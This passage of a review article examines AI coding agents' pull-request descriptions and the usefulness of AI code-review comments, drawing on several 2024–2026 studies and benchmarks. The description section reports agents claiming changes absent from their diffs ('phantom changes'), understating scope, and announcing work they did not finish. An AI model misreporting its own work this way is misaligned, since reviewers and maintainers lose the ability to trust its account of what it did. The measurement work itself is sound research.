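To choose a cut-off, two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand as aligned, partly aligned or misaligned, and agreed closely. The cut-off that best matched their labels was 0.61. Below it were 406 pull requests, or 1.7%, which the paper calls highly inconsistent. The rate varied widely between agents:

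| Agent | Pull requests | Highly inconsistent | Accepted if highly inconsistent | Accepted otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 4.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 0.9% | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 0.8% | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 0.4% | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| All | 23,247 | 1.7% | 28.3% | 80.0% |

Only two of Claude Code's pull requests were highly inconsistent, so its rates in that group mean little.

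To find out what was wrong, the researchers labelled another 374 pull requests that the score had flagged. This brought the hand-labelled total to 974, of which 432 were partly or wholly misaligned. GPT-5.2 drafted eight categories, and two people refined them and sorted the 432. Three categories cover 86% of the cases, illustrated here with `get_setting`:

| Type | Share of the 432 | Invented example |
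|---|---|---|
| Phantom changes: the description includes changes that the agent did not make | 45.4% | "Adds tests for missing settings", with no test in the diff |
| Scope understated: the description omits significant changes | 22.0% | "Updates `get_setting`", when the diff also rewrites the store |
| Placeholder or incomplete: the text is generic | 18.8% | "Work in progress" |

The 45.4% is a share of the 432 descriptions, which include partly misaligned ones, not of the 406. It also isn't the share of phantom changes among all false descriptions. Many of the 432 were sampled because the score flagged them, and the score is good at detecting mentions of tests when the diff contains none.

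### Why the true rate is probably higher

The 1.7% is best read as a rough lower bound, because the score does not take into account what the code does. Describing the `get_setting` change as "internal clean-up, behaviour unchanged" would probably pass, because the text's length suits a small change, it mentions no missing files, and its wording fits a clean-up.

Against the hand labels, the score had a precision of 74% but a recall of only 55%. These figures imply that 42 of the 600 pull requests were clearly misaligned, and that the score identified 23 of them and wrongly flagged 8 others. Correcting the 406 for both kinds of error gives about 550 pull requests, or 2.4%. This estimate may still be too low. The researchers spread the 600 across the range of scores, so the sample probably had a larger share of low scores than the full collection, and a smaller share of misaligned descriptions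 with high scores. They also counted partly aligned descriptions as aligned when they calculated the 1.7%.

Gong and colleagues tried to detect mismatches by using embeddings to measure how similar the description and the change were in meaning. This method flagged 60% of all the pull requests, and only 8% of its flags in the labelled sample were correct. This is a reason for caution about *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026), which reports consistently high similarity in meaning between agents' descriptions and their diffs. High similarity shows that a description is about the right subject, but, as with docstrings, the description can still be false.

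### What the acceptance and merge figures can show

Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests whose descriptions were highly inconsistent with the change, compared with 80.0% of the others. Accepted pull requests took an average of 55.8 hours to merge if they were highly inconsistent and 16.0 hours if they were not. Gong and colleagues link these gaps to reviewers' trust but acknowledge that their study can't establish cause.

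Unfinished work could explain much of the difference in acceptance. Copilot accounts for 234 of the 406 highly inconsistent pull requests, and maintainers merged only 8 of these. Nearly three-quarters of Copilot's misaligned descriptions were phantom changes. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for an empty diff and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that some agents announced changes they then failed to make. Maintainers would close such a pull request whatever its description said. Without Copilot's pull requests, the acceptance rates are about 62% for highly inconsistent pull requests and 83% for the others, so the gap shrinks from 52 percentage points to about 20.

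The gaps remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. They did not adjust for whether the agent had finished the task or whether the code worked. An agent that has misunderstood a task may write both bad code and a bad description, and reviewers may reject the pull request for the code alone.

It isn't clear whether anyone read the descriptions. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the 33,596 pull requests in the original collection. Maintainers can read a pull request without leaving a record, but merging it doesn't prove that they read it.

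The average merge times depend on a few extreme cases. The breakdown by agent covers 112 of the 115 highly inconsistent pull requests that maintainers merged, and those 112 took about 34 hours on average. The other three must have averaged about five weeks to raise the overall figure to 55.8 hours. In the same breakdown, merged pull requests without this level of inconsistency averaged about 13 hours instead of 16. The highly inconsistent ones still took longer, but the difference is about 21 hours instead of 40. Gong and colleagues describe the 40 hours as wasted, but a pull request spends most of its time waiting, so the figure doesn't measure reviewers' work.

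### Agents and people compared

Human descriptions are a low standard. Pirouzkhah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 34% of pull requests had no description. *Evaluating the Impact of Data Cleaning* (Tire, Çakar and Tüzün, 2025) gives examples of descriptions that researchers have used to train and score models. One, from the machine-learning library PyTorch, consists of "fix issue #21271". In another, the writer apologises for the formatting and doesn't describe the change. A model that explained either change properly would get a low score for similarity to the original description.

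Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared the text of 647 pull requests by agents with 571 by people. They looked separately at the messages attached to single commits and at the description of the whole pull request:

| Median score | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Commit message compared with the diff (0 to 1) | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Commit message, rated by GPT-4o (out of 10) | 4 | 2 |
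| Description compared with the commit messages (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.88 |

They conclude that agents are better at describing individual commits, while people are better at summarizing a whole pull request.

The evidence for the first half is moderate. The researchers compared a message with a diff by having an older model write its own message from the diff, then measuring how similar the two messages were. Agents' messages could score higher partly because models write alike. Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge that GPT-4o may also be biased toward text by other models.

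The second half is weaker. The difference is only 0.02, and the score compares the description with the commit messages instead of the code. A description pasted from the commit messages would get nearly full marks, and adding the reason for the change could lower its score. The researchers suggest that agents struggle to combine several commits into one account, but the typical agent pull request in their data had only one commit. A better test would compare agents and people on large changes and check each statement against the full diff.

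### Hallucination in text generated from code changes

In *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation* (2025), Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam did check generated text against the diff, though for commit messages and review comments instead of pull-request descriptions. They trained three small open models on each task and labelled nearly 1,600 outputs by hand:

| Model | Commit messages: hallucinated | Commit messages: unclear | Review comments: hallucinated | Review comments: unclear |
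|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCT5 | 19.5% | 5.6% | 47.0% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6% | 16.4% | 46.2% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.2% | 15.3% | 42.8% | 43.2% |

"Unclear" means the raters could not decide from the diff, often because the text mentioned something outside it, so the true rates could be considerably higher.

Most of the hallucinated commit messages conflicted with the change. One described a fix for "protocol version 3" of a program, but the new code handled versions below 3. Someone searching the history for the cause of a problem in version 2 would probably skip that commit.

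The review comments contained hallucinations more often than the commit messages, which makes sense because a reviewer has to find a problem as well as describe the change. One comment suggested renaming `orderPathKey`, which was not in the code. Another proposed passing a value to a function that already received it. However, Liu and colleagues also count comments that contradict themselves and comments that don't do a review's job, such as "This is a temporary fix", which only describes a change. Between 24% and 27% of the review comments conflicted with the code, which is closer to the rate for commit messages.

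The models are far smaller than those behind the coding agents of late 2026, so the rates are probably out of date. The gap between the two tasks may persist in larger models, because even a capable model can copy facts from a diff more easily than it can judge them.

Liu and colleagues also tested 26 automatic measures for detecting hallucinations. Some used the model's confidence in each word, and others estimated how strongly each part of the diff had influenced the text. They scored each measure by how often it would rank a hallucinated text as more suspicious than a sound one. Guessing would score 50%. The best single measure scored 57% for review comments and 62% for commit messages, and combining measures raised this to 69% and 75%. The combination did nearly as well without a human-written text for comparison, which a working tool would not have.

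The paper also reports that the combined measures classified 82.7% of the review comments correctly. The researchers had left out the unclear and uninformative comments, and about 82% of the rest were hallucinated, so a program that labelled every comment hallucinated would have been right almost as often.

### Fuller descriptions, slower understanding

Reviewers' own reports suggest that descriptions have become fuller without making changes easier to understand. Newman and colleagues asked developers how several problems had changed since AI-assisted authoring began:

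| Problem | More often now | Less often now |
|---|---|---|
| The description did not give needed context | 20% | 47% |
| The reviewer spent extra time understanding poorly explained pull requests | 42% | 25% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |

The third result may reconcile the first two, which seem to conflict. A model can easily fill a description with background, so fewer descriptions lack it. But if the author has not read the code closely, nobody can answer the reviewer's next question, and the reviewer has to work out the change alone. The same survey found larger pull requests, which would take longer to review even if the descriptions were good. The answers come from one company, each question had only about 240 to 320 respondents, and not all respondents saw the same questions.

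Some reviewers respond by relying less on the description. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners to rank eight review activities by time spent, with 1 meaning the most time. Working out the purpose from the description had an average rank of 3.0 for human-written pull requests and 4.0 for AI-written ones. Running the code took a larger share of the effort for AI-written pull requests, with an average rank of 4.9 compared with 6.0 for human-written ones.

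## Review comments: wrong or unwanted remarks, and how developers respond

While a false pull-request description misleads the reviewer, a false review comment makes work for the author of the change, who has to find out that it is false and may alter code that was fine. Developers also reject many comments that are true but unwanted.

### How a review tool works

Most review tools take a similar route from the diff to the posted comment. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, describe CodeRabbit, a commercial tool with more than 200,000 installations on GitHub. Olewicki, Da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of LLM-based Review Comment Generation in Practice*, built a research tool called RevMate on GPT-4o and tried it at the browser maker Mozilla and the games company Ubisoft. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*,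 compared 16 tools that were popular on GitHub in January 2025. Together they show these steps:

1. The tool reads the diff. Of the 16 tools, 11 read the whole change again on every run, while three kept track of the commits they had already reviewed.
2. It gathers related material. CodeRabbit maps how parts of the code depend on each other, runs more than 25 conventional code checkers, and looks up past issues, project settings and earlier feedback from developers. One version of RevMate asks the model which functions and lines it needs, then fetches them. Another fetches past review comments on similar code.
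3. A model drafts comments by following a prompt.
4. A filter removes some of the drafts. RevMate sends them back to the model in a fresh conversation, with instructions to drop praise, mere descriptions and anything that does not fit the code.
5. The tool posts the rest, attached to particular lines, to a file or to the pull request as a whole. Some comments include replacement code that the author can apply directly. RevMate instead shows its comments to a human reviewer, who decides which to publish.

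A tool that rereads the whole change after each fix may repeat itself. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024), a study at the appliance maker Beko, one developer complained that every fix set off a new review and that the later comments were often redundant.

If the second step misses something, the model has to guess. At Ubisoft, reviewers rejected 8% of RevMate's comments as incorrect when it had fetched related code, and 22% when it had fetched past comments instead. At Mozilla the difference was small, with 32% rejected when it had fetched code and 34% when it had fetched past comments.

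In the third step, the model can misread the code, and a poor prompt can lead to vague remarks. The prompt in ChatGPT-CodeReview, the most popular of the 16 tools, was a request for a brief review with any bug risks and improvements. One frequent output was "Without more context, it is difficult to provide further suggestions". CodeRabbit's early open-source tool used a prompt of more than 400 words, which included an instruction to avoid generalities.

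A filter that screens draft comments can let errors through or remove good comments. RevMate's filter receives the draft comments and the change but not the related code, so it is unlikely to catch a mistake that depends on that code. A correct comment can also be hard to use if the tool posts it in the wrong place. ChatGPT-CodeReview attached its remarks to the end of a file's changes, so the developer had to work out which lines they concerned.

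Lin and colleagues traced CodeRabbit's invalid comments to four causes. They collected 31,073 comments that had received a reply, from 239 projects, and had GPT-5.1 classify the replies after checking it against their own labels for 297 of them. Developers had rejected 17,500 of the comments, 10,155 of them because the comment was invalid:

| Cause | False positives (7,570) | Already dealt with (822) | Outside the purpose of the change (1,763) |
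|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading of the code under review | 43.4% | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Poor grasp of how the whole system is meant to work | 43.0% | 9.3% | 35.1% |
| No view of the relevant code in other files | 10.3% | 38.1% | 5.2% |
| No account of the project's plans and other open work | 3.3% | 34.8% | 52.4% |

An example of the first cause is a warning that two names had not been imported, which would crash the program. The developer replied that the function using those names was gone. An example of the second is a warning about an endless loop in code that loads pages of results. The server decides whether there is another page, so the loop does end.

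Giving the model access to more files should reduce comments about issues the project had already handled, but most false positives came from the model misreading the visible code or the system's design.

### Resolution rates for Copilot, Cursor and Codex

On GitHub, a comment on a line of code opens a thread that the author, a reviewer or a maintainer can mark as resolved. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, used this mark to measure how developers responded to 54,713 comments by three tools in 341 popular Python projects:

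| Tool | Comments | Resolved | Resolution rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 45,668 | 33,265 | 72.9% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 4,554 | 67.2% |
| OpenAI Codex | 2,267 | 1,242 | 54.8% |

The ranking may not reflect the tools' quality, because the tools comment on different things. Functional defects (missing or wrongly implemented behaviour) account for 88% of Cursor's resolved comments and 89% of Codex's, but only 18% of Copilot's. Copilot's resolved comments are more often about alternative ways to write the code (22%) or documentation (20%).

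The paper's text needs checking against its tables. The abstract says Copilot accounted for 72.9% of all resolved comments, but the correct figure is 85%. The 72.9% is the share of Copilot's comments that developers resolved. The abstract also reports five tools and 54,791 comments, but the comparison excludes Claude and Devin because they had only 78 comments between them.

A more serious problem is that the end date given for the sample is almost certainly a misprint. According to the paper, the analysis covers pull requests created up to December 2023. But the researchers kept only projects with a pull request after December 2024, so that all the tools could appear, and they collected the data in early 2026. Without the correct date, it is unclear which versions of the tools these rates describe.

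### What makes a comment more likely to succeed

Cynthia and colleagues looked for features that predict whether a person acts on a comment. They counted a comment as useful if a person had resolved its thread and, in some cases, if a developer had replied that the problem was fixed. The strongest predictor was replacement code that the author could apply directly. Of the comments with such code, 75.5% were useful, compared with 64.6% of those without it. After adjustment for length, style and type of explanation, comments with the code still had 1.62 times the odds of being useful.

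Comments did slightly better if they were shorter or if they cited a rule, an example or a benefit. Comments with no explanation had the highest rate, 83.7%, but there were only 653 of them, and most concerned simple matters such as names and documentation.

These predictors are weak. Given one useful comment and one that developers did not act on, the statistical model would rank them correctly 58% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The result also doesn't show that adding code to a comment makes developers accept it, because a tool can more easily supply code when the fix is small and obvious, and developers may accept such fixes anyway. The predictors also mainly describe Copilot, which wrote more than four-fifths of the comments.

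Results by type of comment are less consistent. Researchers often separate comments about defects from comments about maintainability, meaning how easy the code is to understand and change. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, make a similar distinction in a study of 16 review bots in 300 projects:

| Field study | Measure of success | Defects | Maintainability |
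|---|---|---|---|
| Cynthia and colleagues | Resolved, or reported fixed | 67% | 74% |
| Lin and colleagues | Accepted in a reply | 37% | 36% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Suggested code adopted | 17% | 17% |
| Olewicki and colleagues, Mozilla | Published by the reviewer | 5% | 18% |
| Olewicki and colleagues, Ubisoft | Published by the reviewer | 5% | 19% |

The gap is large only in the oldest trial. The tools may account for some of the gap in the first row, because Cursor and Codex comment mostly on defects and have lower rates overall.

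The reasons for rejection differ more clearly between comments about defects and those about maintainability. In the CodeRabbit data, developers rejected 35% of the defect comments as invalid, compared with 25% of the maintainability comments. They rejected 21% and 32%, respectively, because they disagreed over coding practice. This makes sense, because a claim that code will fail can be false, while a proposal to reorganise it is more often a matter of judgement.

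A higher acceptance rate wouldn't make maintainability comments more valuable, because one accepted warning about data loss could matter as much as a hundred accepted variable renames.

### Why developers leave comments unresolved

To find out why threads stayed open, Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved comments to which the author of the pull request had replied. Two researchers sorted them into categories, including these:

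| What the reply showed | Comments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The developer had accepted the comment | 114 | "Fixed" |
| The code was like that on purpose | 112 | The tool objected that an alert disappeared late, but this was the desired behaviour |
| The comment was factually wrong | 63 | The tool complained about the grammar of a message that was already correct |
| The tool had invented something | 4 | The tool claimed that the change removed Java setup steps, which had never existed |
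| The code already had the fix | 12 | The tool warned about an input that a check four lines above already handled |
| The developer dismissed the comment as low-value | 11 | "No it isn't, go home copilot you're drunk" |

In most of the others, developers disputed the comment (39), wanted more discussion (36), handed the work to a colleague or an agent (31), put it off (25) or accepted a known drawback (19). Outright invention accounted for under 1%, far below the hallucination rates that Liu and colleagues found in comments by small models. Their definition was broader, though, and included comments that contradicted the code.

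Core developers, the most active fifth in each project, wrote 72% of the 112 replies that cited intentional design. The paper's summary misleadingly claims that they rejected over 72% of the comments for this reason. Intentional-design replies made up 29% of the sample from core developers and 17% of the sample from others. The difference is plausible, since people who know a project well can better explain why odd-looking code is there.

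These replies may not be typical, because only 1,056 of the 15,652 comments that developers left unresolved received one. Developers who didn't reply may have thought the comment too trivial to answer, or may never have read it.

Other studies also found that many unwanted comments are not wrong. In the CodeRabbit data, 42% of rejected comments were valid but conflicted with a deliberate compromise or the developer's taste. For example, the tool suggested adding error handling to a new function, and the developer replied that the prototype did not need it yet. Another 43% of rejected comments were false positives.

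Zhong and colleagues sampled 383 AI code suggestions that projects had not adopted. The suggested code was incorrect in 28.7% of cases. In 24.0% the developer had fixed the problem another way, and in 16.4% the change was unnecessary or the existing code already handled the problem.

The share of wrong comments depends partly on how researchers define "wrong". Cynthia and colleagues classify the comment about the alert as a clash with intentional design, but it could equally be called a false positive because the alert worked correctly. Excluding accepted comments, factual errors and inventions make up 19% of the discussions. Adding the 37 cases in which the tool objected to expected behaviour raises this to 29%.

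Human reviewers who are unsure of a developer's intentions can ask about them, which the AI tools seldom do. In reviews of human-written code, 31% of human reviewers' comments sought to understand the change, for example by asking why the author had removed something. 88% of the AI tools' comments stated a weakness and proposed a fix without asking anything. If the tool had asked about the alert, the developer could have answered in a few seconds, and nobody would have had to prove the tool wrong.

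Lin and colleagues tried to predict which CodeRabbit comments developers would reject, so that a tool could withhold them. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the other labelled comments and tested it on the 297 they had labelled themselves. It caught 87% of the rejected comments with a precision of 68%. They call this a viable filter, but it would also remove many useful comments. If developers would reject 56 of every 100 comments, as in the full data, the filter would remove about 49 of those and 23 of the other 44, or about half of the comments developers might have accepted or discussed.

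### What a resolved thread means

Resolution rates can understate how often developers act on comments, because developers sometimes fix a problem and leave the thread open. In 114 of the 470 discussions, developers had accepted the comment. If they had also acted on a quarter of all unresolved comments, the share acted on would be about 78% instead of 71%. There is no evidence that unresolved comments without discussion follow this pattern, so the correction could be much smaller.

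The rates can also be too high, because a thread can be closed without any change to the code. A developer may decide that a comment is useless and resolve the thread just to tidy the page. AI agents can close threads too, and Cynthia and colleagues excluded 1,627 such cases when they looked for predictors. Replies don't prove a fix either. In 11.2% of the unadopted suggestions that Zhong and colleagues sampled, someone had claimed that the problem was fixed, but the researchers found no matching commit.

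Data from Beko suggest how common wrong or unwanted review comments might be. The company's tool, based on an open-source reviewer and GPT-4, commented on pull requests, and from May 2024 developers had to label each comment before they could merge their changes into the main version. Cihan and colleagues examined 4,335 pull requests, of which 1,568 had automated reviews. Of 1,408 labelled comments, 73.8% were marked "Resolved", which was supposed to mean that the developer had made the suggested change, and 21.3% were marked "Won't Fix".

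That is about 1,040 resolved comments, but the paper reports only 157 commits after review comments, 88 before any human reviewer had commented and 69 afterwards. One commit can address several comments, but each of these would have had to address almost seven, and the tool left fewer than four per pull request on average. Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that some developers may have chosen "Resolved" when another label was correct. The resolution rate also varied from 55% in one project to 90% in another, which could reflect labelling habits as much as the quality of the comments.

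A code change made in response to a review comment doesn't prove that the comment was right. Suppose `get_setting` is documented as returning `None` for an unknown name but raises an error, and a review tool suggests catching the error and returning `None`. This looks sensible and would fix a real mismatch, but if the team wants the error so that a misspelt name stops the program at once, the new code will hide the misspelling. If the developer applies the suggestion, a study that counts adopted suggestions will record the comment as a success.

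In Sun and colleagues' study, a tool suggested testing that the first and last times in a set of measurements stay exactly the same when the program thins out the data. An experienced developer pointed out that rounding would make this test fail on correct code. The tool then proposed a version that allowed small differences, and the developer adopted it. A less experienced developer might have accepted the first version. One of Beko's developers similarly warned that careless use of the tool's suggestions could introduce severe bugs.

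These acceptance rates do not measure how often such harm occurs. Zhong and colleagues compared code before and after developers adopted suggestions, and found that AI suggestions added 0.24 lines on average, while human ones added 0.09. The AI suggestions also slightly increased the number of possible paths through the code, while the human ones slightly reduced it. These differences are weak evidence of harm because they are tiny and an extra line may be a necessary check.

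### Earlier tools and trials

The early tools on GitHub did much worse. Sun and colleagues found 22,326 comments by the 16 tools in 178 repositories, but only four tools had enough usable comments for a closer look. They kept English comments on pull requests that developers had merged. One model then judged whether each comment made a specific, actionable point, and another judged whether later changes to the file had addressed it:

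| Comments by | Attached to | Comments | Addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-CodeReview | Files | 2,831 | 4.2% |
| code-review-gpt | Files | 773 | 0.9% |
| CodeRabbit's early open-source tool | Lines | 713 | 19.2% |
| ai-codereviewer | Lines | 169 | 6.5% |
| People | Lines | 1,166 | 60.0% |

These tools ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The newer model helped in ChatGPT-CodeReview, where developers addressed 5.5% of the actionable comments from GPT-3.5 and 16.4% of those from GPT-4. But GPT-4 was not enough on its own, because developers addressed only 1.1% of the actionable comments from code-review-gpt, which also used it.

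Developers were also more likely to act on a review that someone had requested. For ChatGPT-CodeReview, the rate was 12.8% for reviews that developers had enabled for a particular pull request and 6.8% for automatic ones. As with replacement code, the request itself may not cause the difference, since people who ask for a review probably want to use it.

Less experienced contributors addressed a larger share of the actionable AI comments. Those with at most 124 earlier commits addressed 16%, while those with more than 1,000 addressed 3%. Experienced developers may make fewer of the simple mistakes that these tools could detect, or may dismiss the comments more quickly.

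At Mozilla and Ubisoft, 59 reviewers used RevMate for five or six weeks in 587 reviews. They published 8.1% of the comments they evaluated at Mozilla and 7.2% at Ubisoft. They considered another 15% at Mozilla and 21% at Ubisoft useful as tips for themselves or the author, but not worth publishing. Mozilla's reviewers rejected 151 of 426 comments as trivial and 142 as incorrect. Ubisoft's reviewers rejected 178 of 1,218 as trivial and 184 as incorrect, and opened another 410 without giving a verdict.

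Reviewers at Ubisoft spent little time on the generated comments, a median of 43 seconds per review. At Beko, the average time from opening a pull request to closing it rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the company introduced its tool. However, the average fell in one of the three projects, and it includes time spent waiting, so the increase does not measure added work.

### Why the rates range from about 1% to above 70%

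Most of the field studies count different things:

| Field study | What counts as success | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cihan and colleagues | The author labels the comment "Resolved" | Labelled comments on merged pull requests | 74% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marks the thread as resolved | All comments by each tool | 55% to 73% |
| Lin and colleagues | The reply shows that the developer will act | Comments with a reply | 36% |
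| Zhong and colleagues | The merged code is closer to the suggestion than to the original | Comments with replacement code | 17% |
| Sun and colleagues | Later changes address the comment | English comments on merged pull requests | 1% to 19% |
| Olewicki and colleagues | A reviewer decides to publish the comment | Comments shown to reviewers | 7% to 8% |

The choice of denominator alone can produce almost the whole range. At Ubisoft, reviewers published 7.2% of the generated comments, and authors later revised the code in question in 74% of those cases. So about 5% of all generated comments were published and followed by a revision, compared with 74% of published comments.

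The CodeRabbit figures have a similar problem. The 36% is a share of only the comments that received a reply. The tool left 332,693 comments in the same projects, and only 3.4% of them received a reply that accepted the suggestion. Some developers must have made the change without replying, so 3.4% understates how many suggestions were accepted. The 36% could be too high or too low, because developers may not reply to comments they accept or to comments they think are worthless. Lin and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 to count a reply as a rejection if it neither agreed nor called in a colleague, so a developer who asked for an explanation could count as rejecting the comment.

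Definitions of success matter just as much. Two studies examined comments with replacement code that developers could apply on GitHub. Cynthia and colleagues found that 75.5% of these comments were useful, while Zhong and colleagues found that projects adopted only 16.6%. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted only if its code, or something close to it, remained in a merged pull request. If a developer agreed with a comment but wrote a different fix, the comment would usually count as a success in the first study and a failure in the second.

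Google's AutoCommenter checks code against the company's coding practices. According to *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024), developers gave explicit feedback on only about 10% of its comments in code review, so the researchers compared earlier and later versions of the code and estimated that developers had resolved about 40% of the comments. They assumed that a comment was resolved if the tool no longer made it on the later version, but an unrelated edit could also make a comment disappear.

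Studying only unmerged pull requests can also lower the share of comments counted as useful. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 98 pull requests that only AI tools had reviewed and that closed without a merge. In 60.2% of them, at most 30% of the comments were useful by the paper's measure, and Copilot's average was about 20%. The paper concludes that noise contributes to abandonment, but showing this would require the same measure for merged pull requests. Authors who abandon a change also have little reason to act on any comment.

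Tools have improved over time, but this explains less of the range than one might expect. The share of CodeRabbit comments that developers accepted rose by about half a percentage point a month between September 2023 and September 2025. But Beko's 2024 tool had about the same rate as Copilot in the much later study by Cynthia and colleagues.

Comparing AI and human suggestions by the same standard is more informative than looking at any single rate. By Zhong and colleagues' strict standard, projects adopted 56.5% of human suggestions and 16.6% of AI ones. In Sun and colleagues' older data, the figures were 60% for people and at most 19% for the tools. Some of this gap probably exists because an author who ignores a colleague may not get approval, but can often ignore a bot without consequence.

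The Ubisoft trial suggests that a human check can make developers as likely to act on generated comments as on human ones. Authors revised the code in response to 74% of the generated comments that reviewers chose to publish, compared with 73% of comments written by people. Reviewers may have picked out the few good comments, or authors may have taken the generated comments more seriously because they appeared under a colleague's name.

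## Review comments: missed defects and findings that vary between runs

Resolution rates cover only the comments that a tool posts. A tool that commented on one pull request in fifty and was always right would have a perfect rate, whatever it missed in the other 49. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) ran Google's review tool, Gemini Code Assist, on 174 pull requests that each contained a known bug. LLM judges rated 78% of its comments useful, but it caught only 8.1% of the bugs.

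### How benchmarks establish what a tool missed

To measure recall, researchers need pull requests whose defects they already know. They have four main sources:

| Source of known problems | How researchers get them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | Collect problems that reviewers raised and authors then fixed | Reviewers overlook defects and also raise matters of taste |
| Later fixes | Trace each bug fix back to the change that introduced the bug | The list lacks bugs that nobody has found yet, and the tracing can blame the wrong change |
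| Stronger tests | Run extra tests on code that passed the usual ones | A test may demand something that nobody asked for |
| Planted errors | Alter working code on purpose | Artificial errors may be easier to spot than real ones |

To trace a bug to the pull request that introduced it, a program takes the lines that the fix changed, looks up which earlier commit last touched them, and finds the pull request that contained that commit. This can identify the wrong pull request, for example when the commit only moved a line. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, used a model to remove such cases from their benchmark, CRBugBench. When they checked 40 of its bugs by hand, 37 were real defects that a reviewer could have detected.

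When researchers plant errors, they know exactly what is wrong. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) mixes planted errors with real code, which makes up 50 of its 150 samples. The paper acknowledges that a program extracted the answers for the real samples, so some of those answers may describe clean-ups instead of bugs. It also acknowledges that Claude Opus judged all the models, including those from its own developer, Anthropic.

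A benchmark can also mark a correct comment as wrong because nobody listed the problem. Suppose the human reviewer of the `get_setting` change asked only for a clearer variable name. A tool that pointed out only the false docstring would then get one false positive for the docstring comment and one miss for the name. Its measured precision would be too low, and its recall would be a poor measure of its ability to find defects.

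Pereira and colleagues avoid this penalty by having LLM judges decide whether each additional comment is a valid suggestion. The scores therefore depend on the judge. Of the three judges they used, every tool got its highest usefulness score from GPT-5.4 and its lowest from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the majority of three developers on 72% of a sample of 60 reviews.

### Problems that human reviewers raised

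For a benchmark based on human reviews, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SWR-Bench*, collected 1,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. In half of them, reviewers had asked for changes that the authors then made, about 950 in all. The other half needed no changes, so any comment on them counts as a false positive. The most successful tool was PR-Review, which gives the model a single, carefully written prompt. These are some of its results:

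| Model | Precision | Recall | Recall for functional problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15% | 36% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 23% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 20% | 38% |

The models found functional problems much more often than problems of structure or style, on which human reviewers also disagree.

The low precision is partly due to the test's design. On pull requests with listed problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision was between 30% and 44%, depending on how many problems there were. Adding an equal number of clean pull requests roughly halved it.

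Measured precision could also be too low because valid findings count as false if the human reviewers didn't list them. Zeng and colleagues read 100 of the functional findings counted as false and sorted them by cause. In 48, the model had ignored the surrounding code. For example, it warned that a value might have the wrong type, although the same commit guaranteed the right one. Another 17 called a change risky only because it was large, and 16 were too vague to act on. None of the named causes covers valid comments on problems the human reviewers had missed, so the study doesn't show how common these were.

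The models in this test are from 2025 or earlier. In a newer benchmark based on human comments, *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), tools including Claude Code, Codex and Devin Review found about 40% of the issues.

### Bugs that people later fixed

The known bugs in CR-Bench-v2 come from problems users reported after the merge. Pereira and colleagues tested each of four models both with a single request and with a setup where the model criticises and revises its own review. Revision raised recall for every model, but the best systems, based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, still found only about a third of the bugs.

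CRBugBench has newer models and more varied code. Its public part contains 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects in five languages. In half of them a human reviewer had caught the bug before the merge, and in the other half someone found it later. Each agent could explore the whole repository, and it ranked its findings by severity:

| Model | Findings per review | Caught in human review: first finding | Caught in human review: first five | Found after merge: first finding | Found after merge: first five |
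|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.3 | 48% | 80% | 36% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 | 46% | 70% | 32% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 44% | 66% | 30% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3 | 45% | 59% | 27% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.1 | 38% | 55% | 21% | 33% |

The percentages are the share of tasks in which the agent listed the known bug first or among its first five findings. GPT-5-mini, the only model in both benchmarks, found about a third of the later-discovered bugs in each. This suggests the higher scores in CRBugBench come mainly from better models rather than easier bugs, though the benchmarks also differ in how much the model could read.

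Yang and colleagues describe a steady improvement between models. Opus 4.6 caught 48% of all the bugs in its first five findings, and Opus 5 caught 72% five months later. Much of this gain comes from longer reviews. Opus 5 lists almost three times as many findings as Opus 4.6, and if only the first finding counts, its lead shrinks to 3 percentage points for bugs caught in review and 9 for the others. CRBugBench does not measure precision, so it doesn't show how many of the extra findings were real.

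The researchers chose equal numbers of bugs that human reviewers had caught and missed, so the human score could only be 50%. Comparing it with the best agent's 72% therefore says little about whether the agent reviews better than people. The results for each group of bugs are more useful. The agent, Opus 5, caught 64% of the bugs that reviewers had missed, but it missed 20% of those they had caught. A project that replaced its reviewers with the agent would miss some of the bugs they now catch.

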